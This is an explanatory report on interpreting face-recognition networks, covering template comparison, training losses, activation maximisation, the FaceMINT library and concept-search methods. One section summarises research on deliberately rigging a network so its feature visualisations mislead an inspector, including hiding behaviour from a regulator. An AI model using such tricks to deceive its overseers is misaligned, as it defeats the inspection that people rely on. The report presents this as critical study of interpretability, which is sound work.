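# Explaining face-recognition decisions by finding the images that most activate a feature

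## How a face-verification network compares two photographs

Face verification automatically checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owners, and airport gates use it to compare travellers with their passport pictures. Modern systems rely on a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, usually 512, and a short piece of code measures how similar the two lists are. If the similarity is above a certain threshold, the system accepts that both photographs show the same person.

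Nobody chose in advance what each of the 512 numbers in the network's output represents, and a person cannot pick out a nose shape or an age by reading them. One way to interpret a number is to look for the images that make it as high as possible and name it after what those images share. Few researchers have tried this directly on the output of face networks, and most of the published work comes from one group at the University of Ljubljana. How much these images can explain depends on the steps between the two photographs and the decision.

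### From photograph to template

The US National Academies' survey *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face-recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face in the picture. Software then marks five points on the face (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotates and scales the picture so that these points fall in standard positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a widely used method for training face networks, and the later *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) both use crops of this kind.

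The National Academies note that a crop this small loses skin pores and single hairs, and often the moles and scars that a forensic examiner might use to tell identical twins apart. The network's features cannot represent details that are missing from the crop.

A colour crop holds 37,632 numbers, three for each pixel, and the feature extractor reduces them to 512 through a series of layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, which gives a stack of new images in which coarse patterns stand out. It then passes every value through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without that step, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Each later layer treats the output of the previous one in the same way, with different weights. The deeper the layer, the less its output looks like a face. Deng and colleagues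 use networks of 50 and 100 layers, which take roughly 9 and 15 milliseconds per face.

The 512 numbers at the end are the template, which many papers call an embedding or a feature vector. The National Academies warn that an attacker can, with some difficulty, use a template to compute a picture that bears some resemblance to the original face, and that the template can reveal other facts about the person, such as sex. Unlike the scrambled code stored for a password, a template therefore holds information that can be recovered, but it comes with no guide to which numbers encode what.

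### The score and the threshold

The comparator usually treats the two templates as arrows from a common origin and measures the angle between them. The match score is the cosine of that angle, the cosine similarity. For templates p and q it is

cos θ = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

where p · q means "multiply the templates number by number and add up the products", and ‖p‖ is the length of the arrow p. Two numbers per template are enough to see it work. Take p = (0.6, 0.8) and q = (0.8, 0.6). The products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which add up to 0.96. Both arrows have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the score is 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. A third template, (0.8, −0.6), scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against p: the two arrows stand at right angles.

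Doubling every number in p would not change the score, because the formula divides by length and so compares only the directions of the arrows. This discards some information about image quality. Kim and colleagues measured the lengths of templates for 1,534 training images and found a correlation of 0.52 with a standard measure of image quality, so sharp, well-lit photographs tend to give longer arrows.

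*Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes the usual rule for the final step, in which the system declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand and a non-match otherwise. With a threshold of 0.4, the system declares p and q a match and the pair with the third template a non-match.

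Developers report similarity scores on their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and at least one from 0 to 19,000. The National Academies caution that none of these scores is a probability, so a score of 0.96 does not mean "96 percent certain". A low score is also ambiguous, because it can result from photographs of two different people or from a badly focused photograph of the same person.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. According to NIST (2019), the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, raising the threshold moves the false match rate towards 0 and the false non-match rate towards 1. Testers therefore hold one rate fixed and report the other.

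Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* is a vendor's summary of NIST's results as of October 2026. The test compares visa photographs with pictures from border crossings, at a threshold that accepts one different-person pair in a million. The best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.14 percent of same-person pairs, and the median developer's algorithm rejected 0.78 percent. When the two photographs differed by 45 degrees or more in yaw, the angle by which a head is turned left or right, these figures rose to 0.24 and 3.85 percent. A turned head now adds few errors for the best algorithm, but it multiplies the median one's wrongful rejections by about five, which means that pose still moves the template far enough to overturn decisions. Deng and colleagues also found that differences in pose and age widened the angles between templates of the same person, and that the best threshold shifted as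 a result.

Verification differs from identification, in which the system compares one photograph with a gallery of stored templates and ranks the entries by score. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9 percent of searches through 12 million mugshots with good photographs. Police searches often use no threshold, so the system returns a list of candidates even if the person is not in the gallery. An explanation of an identification also has to account for the other people in the gallery, because the top entry only has to score higher than the rest. Verification is simpler to explain because it involves one score and one threshold.

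### What training rewards

The weights in the layers come from training on photographs labelled with names. One of the collections that Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training, the network has an extra final layer that stores one arrow, described by 512 numbers, for each person. This arrow serves as a centre for that person's photographs. The training program takes a batch of photographs, computes a template for each, and measures the angle from each template to every centre. It uses the angles to calculate a single number, the loss, which is small only if the templates lie much closer to their own person's centre than to anyone else's. It then changes all the weights and centres slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. Over many thousands of steps, the templates of each person's photographs move closer together and farther from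 those of other people.

Deng and colleagues added a handicap, the margin. Their loss for a photograph of person y is

−log [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle to the right centre, the sum runs over the angles θ_j to all the wrong ones, s is a scaling factor of 64, and m is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. The formula treats the template as if it lay 29 degrees further from its own centre than it really does.

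Suppose there are only two people, and a template lies 40 degrees from the right centre and 60 degrees from the wrong one. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50. Without the margin, the photograph is correctly classified and the loss is practically zero, so training would barely change the weights. With the margin, 40 degrees becomes about 69, and the cosine drops to 0.36, below the 0.50 for the wrong centre. The loss is now about 8.7, so the weights keep changing until the template is much closer to the right centre than to the wrong one. Other methods in the family, such as SphereFace and CosFace, put the margin elsewhere in the formula, and AdaFace varies it with image quality.

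The effect also holds for people who were not in the training data. When Deng and colleagues tested one of their smaller networks on such people, templates lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of their own person's photographs, while the nearest other person's centre was on average 67 degrees away. Engineers can therefore discard the layer of stored centres after training and use the network on new faces.

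This loss uses only angles, which do not depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the two short templates from the earlier example by 45 degrees changes (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.14, 0.99) and (0.8, 0.6) to (0.14, 0.99). The score is still 0.96, but the first number, which was positive and fairly large for both photographs, is now small and differs in sign between them. Any meaning somebody had worked out for that number before the rotation would no longer apply, even though the loss and every accept or reject decision would be unchanged. The same holds for templates of 512 numbers, provided that the same rotation applies to all templates and centres.

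In practice, the choice of axes matters slightly, because the last step in the ArcFace network rescales each of the 512 numbers separately. But no term in the loss rewards the network for making a single number track the width of a nose, or track one thing instead of several. The loss also doesn't restrict the network to the face. Kim and colleagues point out that when a training image is too degraded to identify, a network can lower its loss by using clothing colour or image resolution instead.

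### Units, directions and features

A unit is one number that the network computes, such as one coordinate of the template. Much of the literature calls it a neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of units, measured as a single quantity. The rotated numbers above are examples, since −0.14 is 0.71 times the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8) minus 0.71 times the second. A feature is whatever a unit or a direction responds to, such as thick glasses or a head turned to the left.

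A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length theory of deep learning, describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. According to the book, such mixtures arise because the architecture fixes the coordinate axes but training determines the directions of the features, which need not line up with those axes.

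In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. The idea owes much to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained very small networks to see when this happens. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it by recording three colours with only two numbers. One can draw the colours as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Pure red then has a value of 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along the other two, and a function that replaces negative values with zero removes the error. Errors arise when several features occur at once, so the scheme suits rare features.

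Polysemantic units and superposition often occur together, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly distinguishes them. Superposition may produce some of the polysemantic units that researchers find, but a rotation of the axes could produce others, even in a network with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately.

### Two questions about a decision

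A traveller turned away at the gate might ask which parts of the two photographs lowered the score. The usual answer is a heat map, a copy of each photograph with the influential pixels coloured in. Lu and colleagues say the map should mark the regions that are similar for the network if the system reports a match, and the dissimilar regions if it reports a non-match. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne seek only the regions that make a face both more like one person and less like a particular other person.

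A heat map shows where in a photograph the network responded. If it highlights the area around the eyes, the network may have responded to the shape of the eyelids, the frame of a pair of glasses or a shadow under the brow, and the map would look much the same in all three cases.

The other question is what the network's internal features represent, regardless of which two photographs are being compared. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues separate these two lines of research in *FaceMINT*, a software library from the Ljubljana group. They pursue the internal one because, they argue, face templates are highly entangled, meaning that each number combines several sources of variation. This report addresses the same question. Activation maximisation is one way to answer it. A program starts from an image, often plain noise, and changes it in small steps so that a chosen unit or direction responds as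 strongly as possible. A person then looks at the result and tries to name what it shows. If the name is right, it applies to every photograph the network processes, but it doesn't show how much the feature added to the score of any one pair.

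## Computing an image that excites a feature as strongly as possible

Activation maximisation has a simple formal goal. If aᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for an image x, the program looks for

x* = arg max [ aᵢ(x) − R(x) ]

where "arg max" means the image for which the bracket is largest. R(x) is a penalty, which is high for images that the researcher wants to avoid, such as very bright or very noisy ones. Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, credit this form of the objective to Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Rot and colleagues use the same form for face networks.

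If the feature is a direction v in template space, aᵢ(x) is the sum of the template's coordinates weighted by the entries of v. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of directions in general image classifiers, divides this sum by the length of the activation vector. For face templates, the plain sum can rise because the whole template gets longer. Kim and colleagues found that sharp photographs tend to have longer templates, so the search may partly favour sharpness. With the division, the value can also rise because the rest of the template shrinks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, dealt with a similar problem in object classifiers. The probability of one class can rise just because the scores of all the others fall, so they maximised the raw class score instead.

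### Gradient ascent, and what it finds

The 37,632 numbers in a face crop allow far too many combinations to try out, so the program improves the image little by little. It fills the crop with random values, runs it through the network and notes the activation. It then works backwards through the layers, from the feature to the pixels, to calculate the gradient: for each of the 37,632 numbers, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. Finally it adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image,

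x ← x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x

where η is the step size, and starts again with the new image. It stops when the activation hardly rises any more, or after a fixed number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the method works for any network with computable gradients, but that it may find only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve although a quite different image might score higher. Training uses the same calculation. The difference, as Simonyan and colleagues point out, is that training adjusts the weights, while here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

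A toy example with two pixels shows what comes out. Let the feature be a plain weighted sum, a(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. Without any limit on the image there is no best answer, because doubling both pixels doubles the activation. Now require the image, taken as an arrow, to have length 1. The activation equals the length of the weight arrow w = (3, 1), times the length of the image, times the cosine of the angle between them. Both lengths are fixed, so the activation is highest when the angle is zero:

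x* = w / ‖w‖ = (0.95, 0.32), with activation √10 ≈ 3.16

The best image is the feature's own weight pattern, scaled to the permitted length. Gradient ascent approaches it quickly. If the search starts from (0, 1), with a step size of 0.1 and a rescaling to length 1 after every step, the activation rises from 1 to 1.75, 2.29 and 2.63 in the first three steps and approaches the maximum of 3.16.

Changing the constraint can change the best image for the same feature. If each pixel may take any value between 0 and 1, the best image is (1, 1), plain white, with an activation of 4. The feature x₁ + 3x₂ has the same best image, so nobody could tell the two features apart by looking at it. If the program subtracts half the squared length of the image as a penalty, it finds (3, 1), the weight pattern again. If it also subtracts the squared difference between the two pixels, to favour smooth images,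 it finds (2.2, 1.8), a blurred version of the pattern. A computed image therefore depends on both the feature and the constraint, and a viewer has to know the constraint to interpret it.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the method, in its fixed-length version, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Their networks were tiny by current standards and processed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They started the search for each unit from nine random images and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they tested each pattern on the other units, it mostly excited only the unit they had computed it for.

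Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier they trained on 1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They started from an all-zero image and penalized the image's squared length, and their results often combined several aspects of an object in one picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert collected the refinements made since then in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and added their own. Much of the later work, including FaceMINT, builds on their code.

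In larger networks, one image per feature can be misleading. Olah and colleagues showed a unit whose single best image looked like the top of a dog's head. They then computed several images together, with an extra term in the objective that penalised similarity between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. Another unit responded to the faces of cats and foxes but also to car bodies. Because the extra term pushes the images to differ, it can also add unrelated details to them, such as eyes.

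### Why the raw result looks like noise

If the only constraint is a limit on pixel values, the program usually returns a fine texture that is meaningless but activates the feature very strongly. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

Part of the reason gradient ascent produces faint noise is that small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a linear feature of a face crop has weights of about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Shifting each of the crop's 37,632 values by only 0.05, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the activation by about 19. Shifting the values in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by ten times as much raises it by at most 1.5. Faint noise across the whole image can therefore raise the activation much more than a visible change in one place. A deep network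 is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly for small changes, and gradient ascent consists of small changes.

The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many networks shrink the image between layers by computing values only at every second position. When the program works backwards through such a layer, some pixels receive more of the gradient than their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues consider this an important cause but say they do not fully understand the effect. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) adds that the noise is weaker in networks whose training made them robust to adversarial examples.

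### Penalties and random shifts

The oldest remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The usual formula, total variation, is

R(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^(β/2)

where i and j number the rows and columns and β sets how heavily large jumps count. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both suppress genuine edges along with the noise, which in a face would include wrinkles, eyelids and the frames of glasses. Yosinski and colleagues combined several such measures to get clearer images. Punjabi and Katsaggelos found that two simple ones were enough for a common object classifier: cutting off pixel values outside the normal range, and replacing each pixel with the median of its 5 by 5 neighbourhood at every fourth step. Penalties remain in use. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing the internal features of image classifiers, visualises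 each feature with a total-variation penalty, a length penalty and random transformations.

Random transformations are the second common remedy. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that it maximises the average activation over many versions of the image. Noise that depends on the exact position of single pixels no longer excites the feature when the image moves, but a curve or an eye still does. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

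Rot and colleagues note that face networks are sensitive to misaligned crops. A shift of 16 pixels is a seventh of the width of a 112-pixel crop. Shifts that work well for a network for everyday objects could therefore weaken the feature that the researcher wants to display.

### Building the image from something other than pixels

The program can adjust pixels or any other set of numbers from which it can build an image, as long as it can calculate gradients through the building process. The set it adjusts is called the image parameterisation. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) explain why the choice of parameterisation changes the result even when the objective stays the same. A different parameterisation can make the search easier or change which of many local maxima it is likely to reach. Some parameterisations also make certain images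 impossible to produce.

The Fourier parameterisation describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, and the program adjusts the strength and position of each wave. In natural images the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah and colleagues rescale the waves so that all have equal energy, and remove the usual correlations between the colour channels. As a result, the program builds up broad shapes early instead of accumulating ripples. It can still produce fine detail if the gradient consistently points towards it over many steps. Olah and colleagues found that images developed faster this way and looked considerably better.

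A pattern-producing network is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The program draws the image by running the network on every pixel, and adjusts only this small network's weights. Since nearby coordinates give similar colours, the images have flowing shapes that Mordvintsev and colleagues compare to paintings made with light. Deeper networks allow finer detail.

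The deep image prior also uses a network to generate the image, but a convolutional one, built from the weighted sums of neighbouring values described earlier. The network starts with random weights and has never processed a photograph. It is useful because its architecture alone tends to produce coherent edges and surfaces.

Generator networks restrict the search much further. A researcher first trains a network to turn short lists of numbers into realistic pictures, and the program then searches only among those lists. The results look like photographs, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then separate what the network under study contributes from what the generator contributes. The objection is particularly serious for faces, because a generator that can only draw faces will return a face with eyes and a mouth even for a feature that responds only to a dark background.

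Fel and colleagues designed MACO to produce natural-looking images without a trained generator. In the wave description, each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO sets each wave's magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and changes only the phases. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the program can't produce noise made of strong fine ripples. The magnitudes hold no information about position, so fixing them doesn't push the image towards a face or any other object.

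The MACO paper compares its method with the older Fourier method on three large classifiers, using 500 images for each. For ResNetV2, a separate classifier assigned 90 percent of the MACO images to the right class, but only 20 percent of the Fourier images. Making the images look more natural lowers activation, though. On another network, removing the random crops and added noise that MACO also uses raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less natural. The paper also acknowledges that a feature may respond to something no natural image contains, which a method that enforces natural statistics could hide.

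Several of these parameterisations can include a transparency channel. The program gives each pixel an opacity, puts a new random background behind the image at every step, and multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity. Regions that matter little to the feature then become transparent. On a face, this could show whether a feature depends on the beard alone or on the whole lower half of the head.

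### Sampling many images instead of one

Newer methods use diffusion models, generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one extreme image is the wrong thing to look for. They want a whole collection of images that excite the feature but remain close to natural ones. If p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation, they draw images with probability

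q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(β s(x))

where β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose one image has probability 0.01 and activation 2, and a rarer one has probability 0.0001 and activation 6. With β = 1, the common image is still almost twice as likely to appear in the sample. With β = 2, the rare one is about 30 times as likely.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all collections with a given average activation, this one departs least from natural images. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they compared their formula with a hard cutoff, which keeps only points above a certain activation. When both reached an average activation of 7, the cutoff had moved the distribution by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula had moved it by 0.51. They then applied the method to features of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network.

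They also criticise two other diffusion-based methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER (both 2025), which search for a text prompt that produces images that excite the feature. A prompt can express only part of what a feature responds to. This would be a limitation with faces, because many differences between people have no short description. Sampling without prompts avoids this problem but still depends on the diffusion model. If the model seldom generates a certain kind of face, that kind will be rare in the sample even if the feature responds strongly to it.

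### FaceMINT on two face networks

Rot and colleagues published the FaceMINT library in *Image and Vision Computing* in January 2026. It offers four parameterisations: plain pixels, Fourier, pattern-producing network and deep image prior. A user can combine these with penalties on length and total variation, with the term that keeps several images different, and with a transparency channel. FaceMINT does not include MACO or a trained generator.

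They tested it on two face networks: AdaFace, which is convolutional, and SwinFace, a transformer that divides the image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. The photographs came from Glint360K, which they describe as the largest public collection for face recognition. The program can target a unit, a channel or a whole layer. A channel is one of the stacked images that a layer produces. For a channel, the program maximises the average over all positions, and for a whole layer, the average over all channels and positions.

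The best parameterisation depended on the depth of the target. For a channel in an early layer, plain pixels and the Fourier version worked well and showed repeating patterns, edges and simple shapes. For the last layer and for template units, the deep image prior gave the clearest facial structure, while the pattern-producing network gave more smeared faces. For each target, the four parameterisations produced somewhat similar images of very different quality.

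Rot and colleagues judged the results by eye, asking whether each image contained eyes, a nose and a mouth in the right arrangement. This standard favours images that look like faces, but an image can look like a face without showing what sets one feature apart from another. The agreement between the four parameterisations is better evidence, because a detail that appears with all of them is unlikely to come from any one. Rot and colleagues attribute the success of the deep image prior to a preference for facial shapes, but its network has random weights and therefore no information about faces. It favours coherent surfaces and edges, so the facial arrangement must come from the recognition network. This makes the images more informative than similar ones from a trained face generator would be.

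Rot and colleagues got more coherent images when they replaced single template units with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a template as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. But they still could not produce a coherent image for about 20 percent of the AdaFace directions they sampled at random, or for about 75 percent of the SwinFace ones.

A feature can have a clear meaning even when the program fails to produce an image for it. The features without an image included "baseball caps" in AdaFace and "eyeglasses" in SwinFace, both easy to recognise in a photograph. The failed runs ended with much lower activations than the successful ones, so the program had failed to excite the feature strongly, rather than finding an image that did so but that people can't interpret. Ordinary photographs of people in caps or glasses do excite these features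 strongly.

### Is the transformer to blame?

Rot and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains the gap between the two networks. A convolutional network applies the same weighted sums to neighbouring pixels everywhere, so the grid structure of images is built into it, whereas a transformer has to learn this structure. They expect the search to work better when the structure is built in. They leave open whether the problem comes from the networks or from their library.

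The explanation is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because the two networks differ in more than architecture. They were trained on different photographs with different losses, and SwinFace also learned to estimate age, expression and other attributes.

Fel and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether transformers are harder to visualise than convolutional networks. With the older Fourier method, high-frequency noise spoiled the images for a large convolutional network as well as for transformers, and they suspect that depth is the cause. With MACO, the images for a standard transformer, ViT, were closer to real photographs of the same class than those for the convolutional ResNetV2. But separate classifiers recognised the ResNetV2 images more often, and human viewers found ViT harder to interpret than two convolutional networks. Transformers may well be somewhat harder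 to visualise, but a better parameterisation improved the images for both types of network, so part of the 75 percent could come from the four parameterisations in FaceMINT. The deep image prior is itself convolutional, so it may suit AdaFace better.

The type of autoencoder is another possible cause. Rot and colleagues present eight labelled features for each network, but have no image for two of the AdaFace features and six of the SwinFace ones. All six SwinFace features without an image come from the same type, the gated sparse autoencoder. The other two, "squinting" and "red cheeks", come from other types and have images. None of the eight AdaFace features comes from a gated autoencoder. These sixteen features are a small, hand-picked set, but within it the type of autoencoder predicts failure better than the type of network does.

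A proper test would require training a convolutional network and a transformer on the same photographs with the same loss, using the same type of autoencoder for both, and trying several parameterisations, including MACO. Until someone does this, the 20 and 75 percent figures are known to hold only for the two networks and one set of tools tested.

### The case against trusting these images

Even a clear image with a high activation may do little to help explain how the network processes real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using a test on an ordinary network, a mathematical proof and two deliberate deceptions.

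For one deception, they added a small circuit of six units to Inception-V1, an object classifier. They had trained one of the six to distinguish natural photographs from the synthetic images that appear during activation maximisation, and it was right 99.49 percent of the time. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the response of, say, a unit for feathers. When the input is synthetic, it passes on the response of a unit for doughnuts. Someone who visualises the new unit therefore sees a doughnut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Adding such circuits to every unit in the last layer lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a variant of the circuit, the visualisation was a picture of the Mona Lisa.

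The other deception works without a detector, because computed images usually excite a unit far more than any real photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that is zero at every activation level real photographs produce and dominates at higher levels. The images computed for all 512 units in one layer of another network were then almost identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

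Both tricks require access to the network's weights, so they matter most when a company has to satisfy an outside inspector. Geirhos and colleagues mention a firm that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. A researcher who examines a published face network has little reason to worry about sabotage. A more general concern is that the computed image may drive a feature well beyond the values that photographs produce. It then shows how the feature behaves at activations that no traveller's photograph will cause.

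To test whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues computed an image for each class in an unmodified Inception-V1. They then compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those of real photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. Computed images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers accept that a computed image may differ from a photograph in fine texture, but the difference persisted in layers that respond to parts of objects, where they think a good visualisation should match.

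This is the most worrying of their results for anyone who uses the method in good faith, though it covers only one network and one way of computing the images. MACO may reduce the problem. Fel and colleagues measured, among other things, the distance between computed images and real photographs of the same class in a network's intermediate layers. For ResNetV2, MACO reduced this distance from 1,837 to 1,248. They don't report the distance between real photographs, so it isn't clear how much of the gap remains.

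The layer-by-layer test would be easy to adapt to faces. For the "infants" feature, it could compare the computed image with the top-activating photographs at every layer of AdaFace. Pairs of those photographs would give the upper reference value for similarity, and unrelated faces would give the lower one. Rot and colleagues compared computed images with photographs by eye, which can't show whether the network processes both in the same way to reach the same response.

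Suppose a user knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, this knowledge does not guarantee that the user can predict the unit's value for a new image, or even tell whether it will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This is true even if the unit only computes a weighted sum of two or more pixels.

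The toy example from earlier shows why. Take the features 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Both are highest for the white image (1, 1), with a value of 4, and lowest for the black image (0, 0), with a value of 0, so these two images can't show which feature is which. But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 3 and the second gives 1, on opposite sides of the midpoint. If image length were fixed at 1 instead, the best images would be (0.95, 0.32) for the first feature and (0.32, 0.95) for the second, which would tell them apart. This works only because the features are linear. A deep network can behave in many different ways away from its maximum, whatever the constraint.

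The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible function in a class, including very contrived ones, but it does not show how often the images mislead in networks that people actually train. There is also a partial exception. If a unit's value can change only slowly as the image changes, and the user knows how slowly, the user can sometimes tell which extreme a new image is closer to. This suggests that networks with robust training, which also produce less noise, might suit the method better.

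Later studies have not refuted the criticism or abandoned the method. *Probing the Probes* computed images for six concepts, including cats, boats and pool tables, and found them consistent with the real images closest to each concept. Zhou and colleagues side with the critics, arguing that activation maximisation with penalties can produce images unlike anything in the natural distribution. They propose sampling as a replacement.

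Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful for suggesting what a feature might respond to, but they advise against using them to confirm such a guess. Like Olah and colleagues before them, they recommend that researchers always look at real images alongside the computed ones. They warn, however, that someone with access to a network can also manipulate which real images excite a unit most.

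## Finding the real photographs that excite a feature most

A researcher can search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite a feature most, instead of computing an image. A program runs the face network on every photograph and stores the templates. It then calculates the feature's value for each template and displays the photographs with the highest values, in descending order. A person looks for something these top-activating photographs share and names the feature after it.

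The ranking depends on the feature. For example, three of the short templates from earlier are p = (0.6, 0.8), q = (0.8, 0.6) and r = (0.8, −0.6). If the feature is the second coordinate, the order from highest to lowest is p, q, r. If it is the direction (0.71, −0.71), their values are −0.14, 0.14 and 0.99 respectively, so the order is reversed.

Running the network is the slow part, but it has to be done only once. Rot and colleagues computed the templates for the Glint360K collection in advance and reused them for every later search. The collection yields about 17 million templates, according to *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group in Ljubljana. At four bytes per number, the templates take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

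The search needs no gradients, penalties or image parameterisation, and it can't return noise. It also works for features on which activation maximisation fails, such as "baseball caps" and "eyeglasses".

### How FaceMINT chooses and labels features

Rot and colleagues rank photographs by how strongly they activate the features of sparse autoencoders, rather than single template units. They trained four types of autoencoder for each of the two face networks, each with 65,536 features. This gives about half a million ranked lists, too many to look through, so they sampled 200 features per autoencoder, or 0.3 percent.

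A feature fires on a photograph if its value there is not zero. They sampled only from features that fire on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs, which is 170 to 17,000 photographs in a collection of 17 million. They also rejected any feature that fires only on photographs of one person, because they wanted features that apply to people in general.

For each remaining feature, the program ranks the photographs that activate it, starting with the strongest activation. Two examiners independently inspect up to 256 of the top-ranked photographs and check whether most of them share a pattern. They also look at an image computed with the deep image prior, which should ideally show the same pattern. The feature counts as interpretable if both examiners interpret it the same way.

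Requiring two people to agree guards against one person imagining a pattern. But the standard is still lenient, since a pattern needs to appear in only 129 of the 256 photographs to count as a majority. Rot and colleagues do not report how often the examiners disagreed.

They also do not report how many of the sampled features received a label, only that "relatively few" have a readily apparent meaning. The sixteen labelled features they present could be nearly all that they found or a selection from hundreds. So the examples show that some features of a face template can be named, but not how much of a template a person could read this way.

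### What the firing range leaves out

Rot and colleagues chose the range for practical reasons. Features that fire less often usually give an examiner too few photographs to compare, unless those photographs all show one person. The researchers found no visible pattern in the vast majority of features that fire on more than 10 percent of the collection, even among the highest-ranked photographs.

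Both exclusions remove many features. In the gated autoencoder, one of the four types, most of the rarely firing features respond to only 10 to 100 photographs, so they fall below the range.

The features above the range matter more for explaining a single photograph. If all 65,536 features of an autoencoder fired on 1 photograph in 1,000, the most that the range allows, the average photograph would have about 66 active features. Rot and colleagues report averages between 200 and 941, depending on the autoencoder and the network. At least two thirds of the features active in an average photograph must therefore fire more often than 1 time in 1,000. The protocol never samples these features, so someone describing one traveller's template in words would find that the examiners had skipped most of its active features. This count ignores the features' size, so it doesn't show how much of the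 template they account for.

### Starting from a word

Todorov and colleagues' method, SCOUT, automates the labelling. It starts with a word, such as "bald", and searches for a feature that fits it, whereas FaceMINT's examiners start with a feature and look for a word to describe it. SCOUT's autoencoders are smaller than FaceMINT's, with 8,192 features, of which 32 on average are active in a photograph.

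CLIP is a vision-language model that scores how well a picture fits a piece of text. For "bald", Todorov and colleagues wrote three phrases that describe the concept ("bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp") and three that describe its absence ("thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting"). CLIP uses these six phrases to score every photograph in Glint360K for baldness. The program keeps the 1,024 photographs with the highest scores and the 1,024 with the lowest.

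It then calculates a selectivity score for each feature n and concept c,

Sₙ(c) = rₙ⁺(c) − rₙ⁻(c)

where rₙ⁺ is the share of the photographs with the concept on which the feature fires, and rₙ⁻ is the same share for the photographs without it. If a feature fires on 780 of the 1,024 bald people and on 44 of the 1,024 others, its selectivity is 0.762 − 0.043 = 0.719. A feature that ignores baldness scores about 0, and one that fires mainly on people with hair has a negative score.

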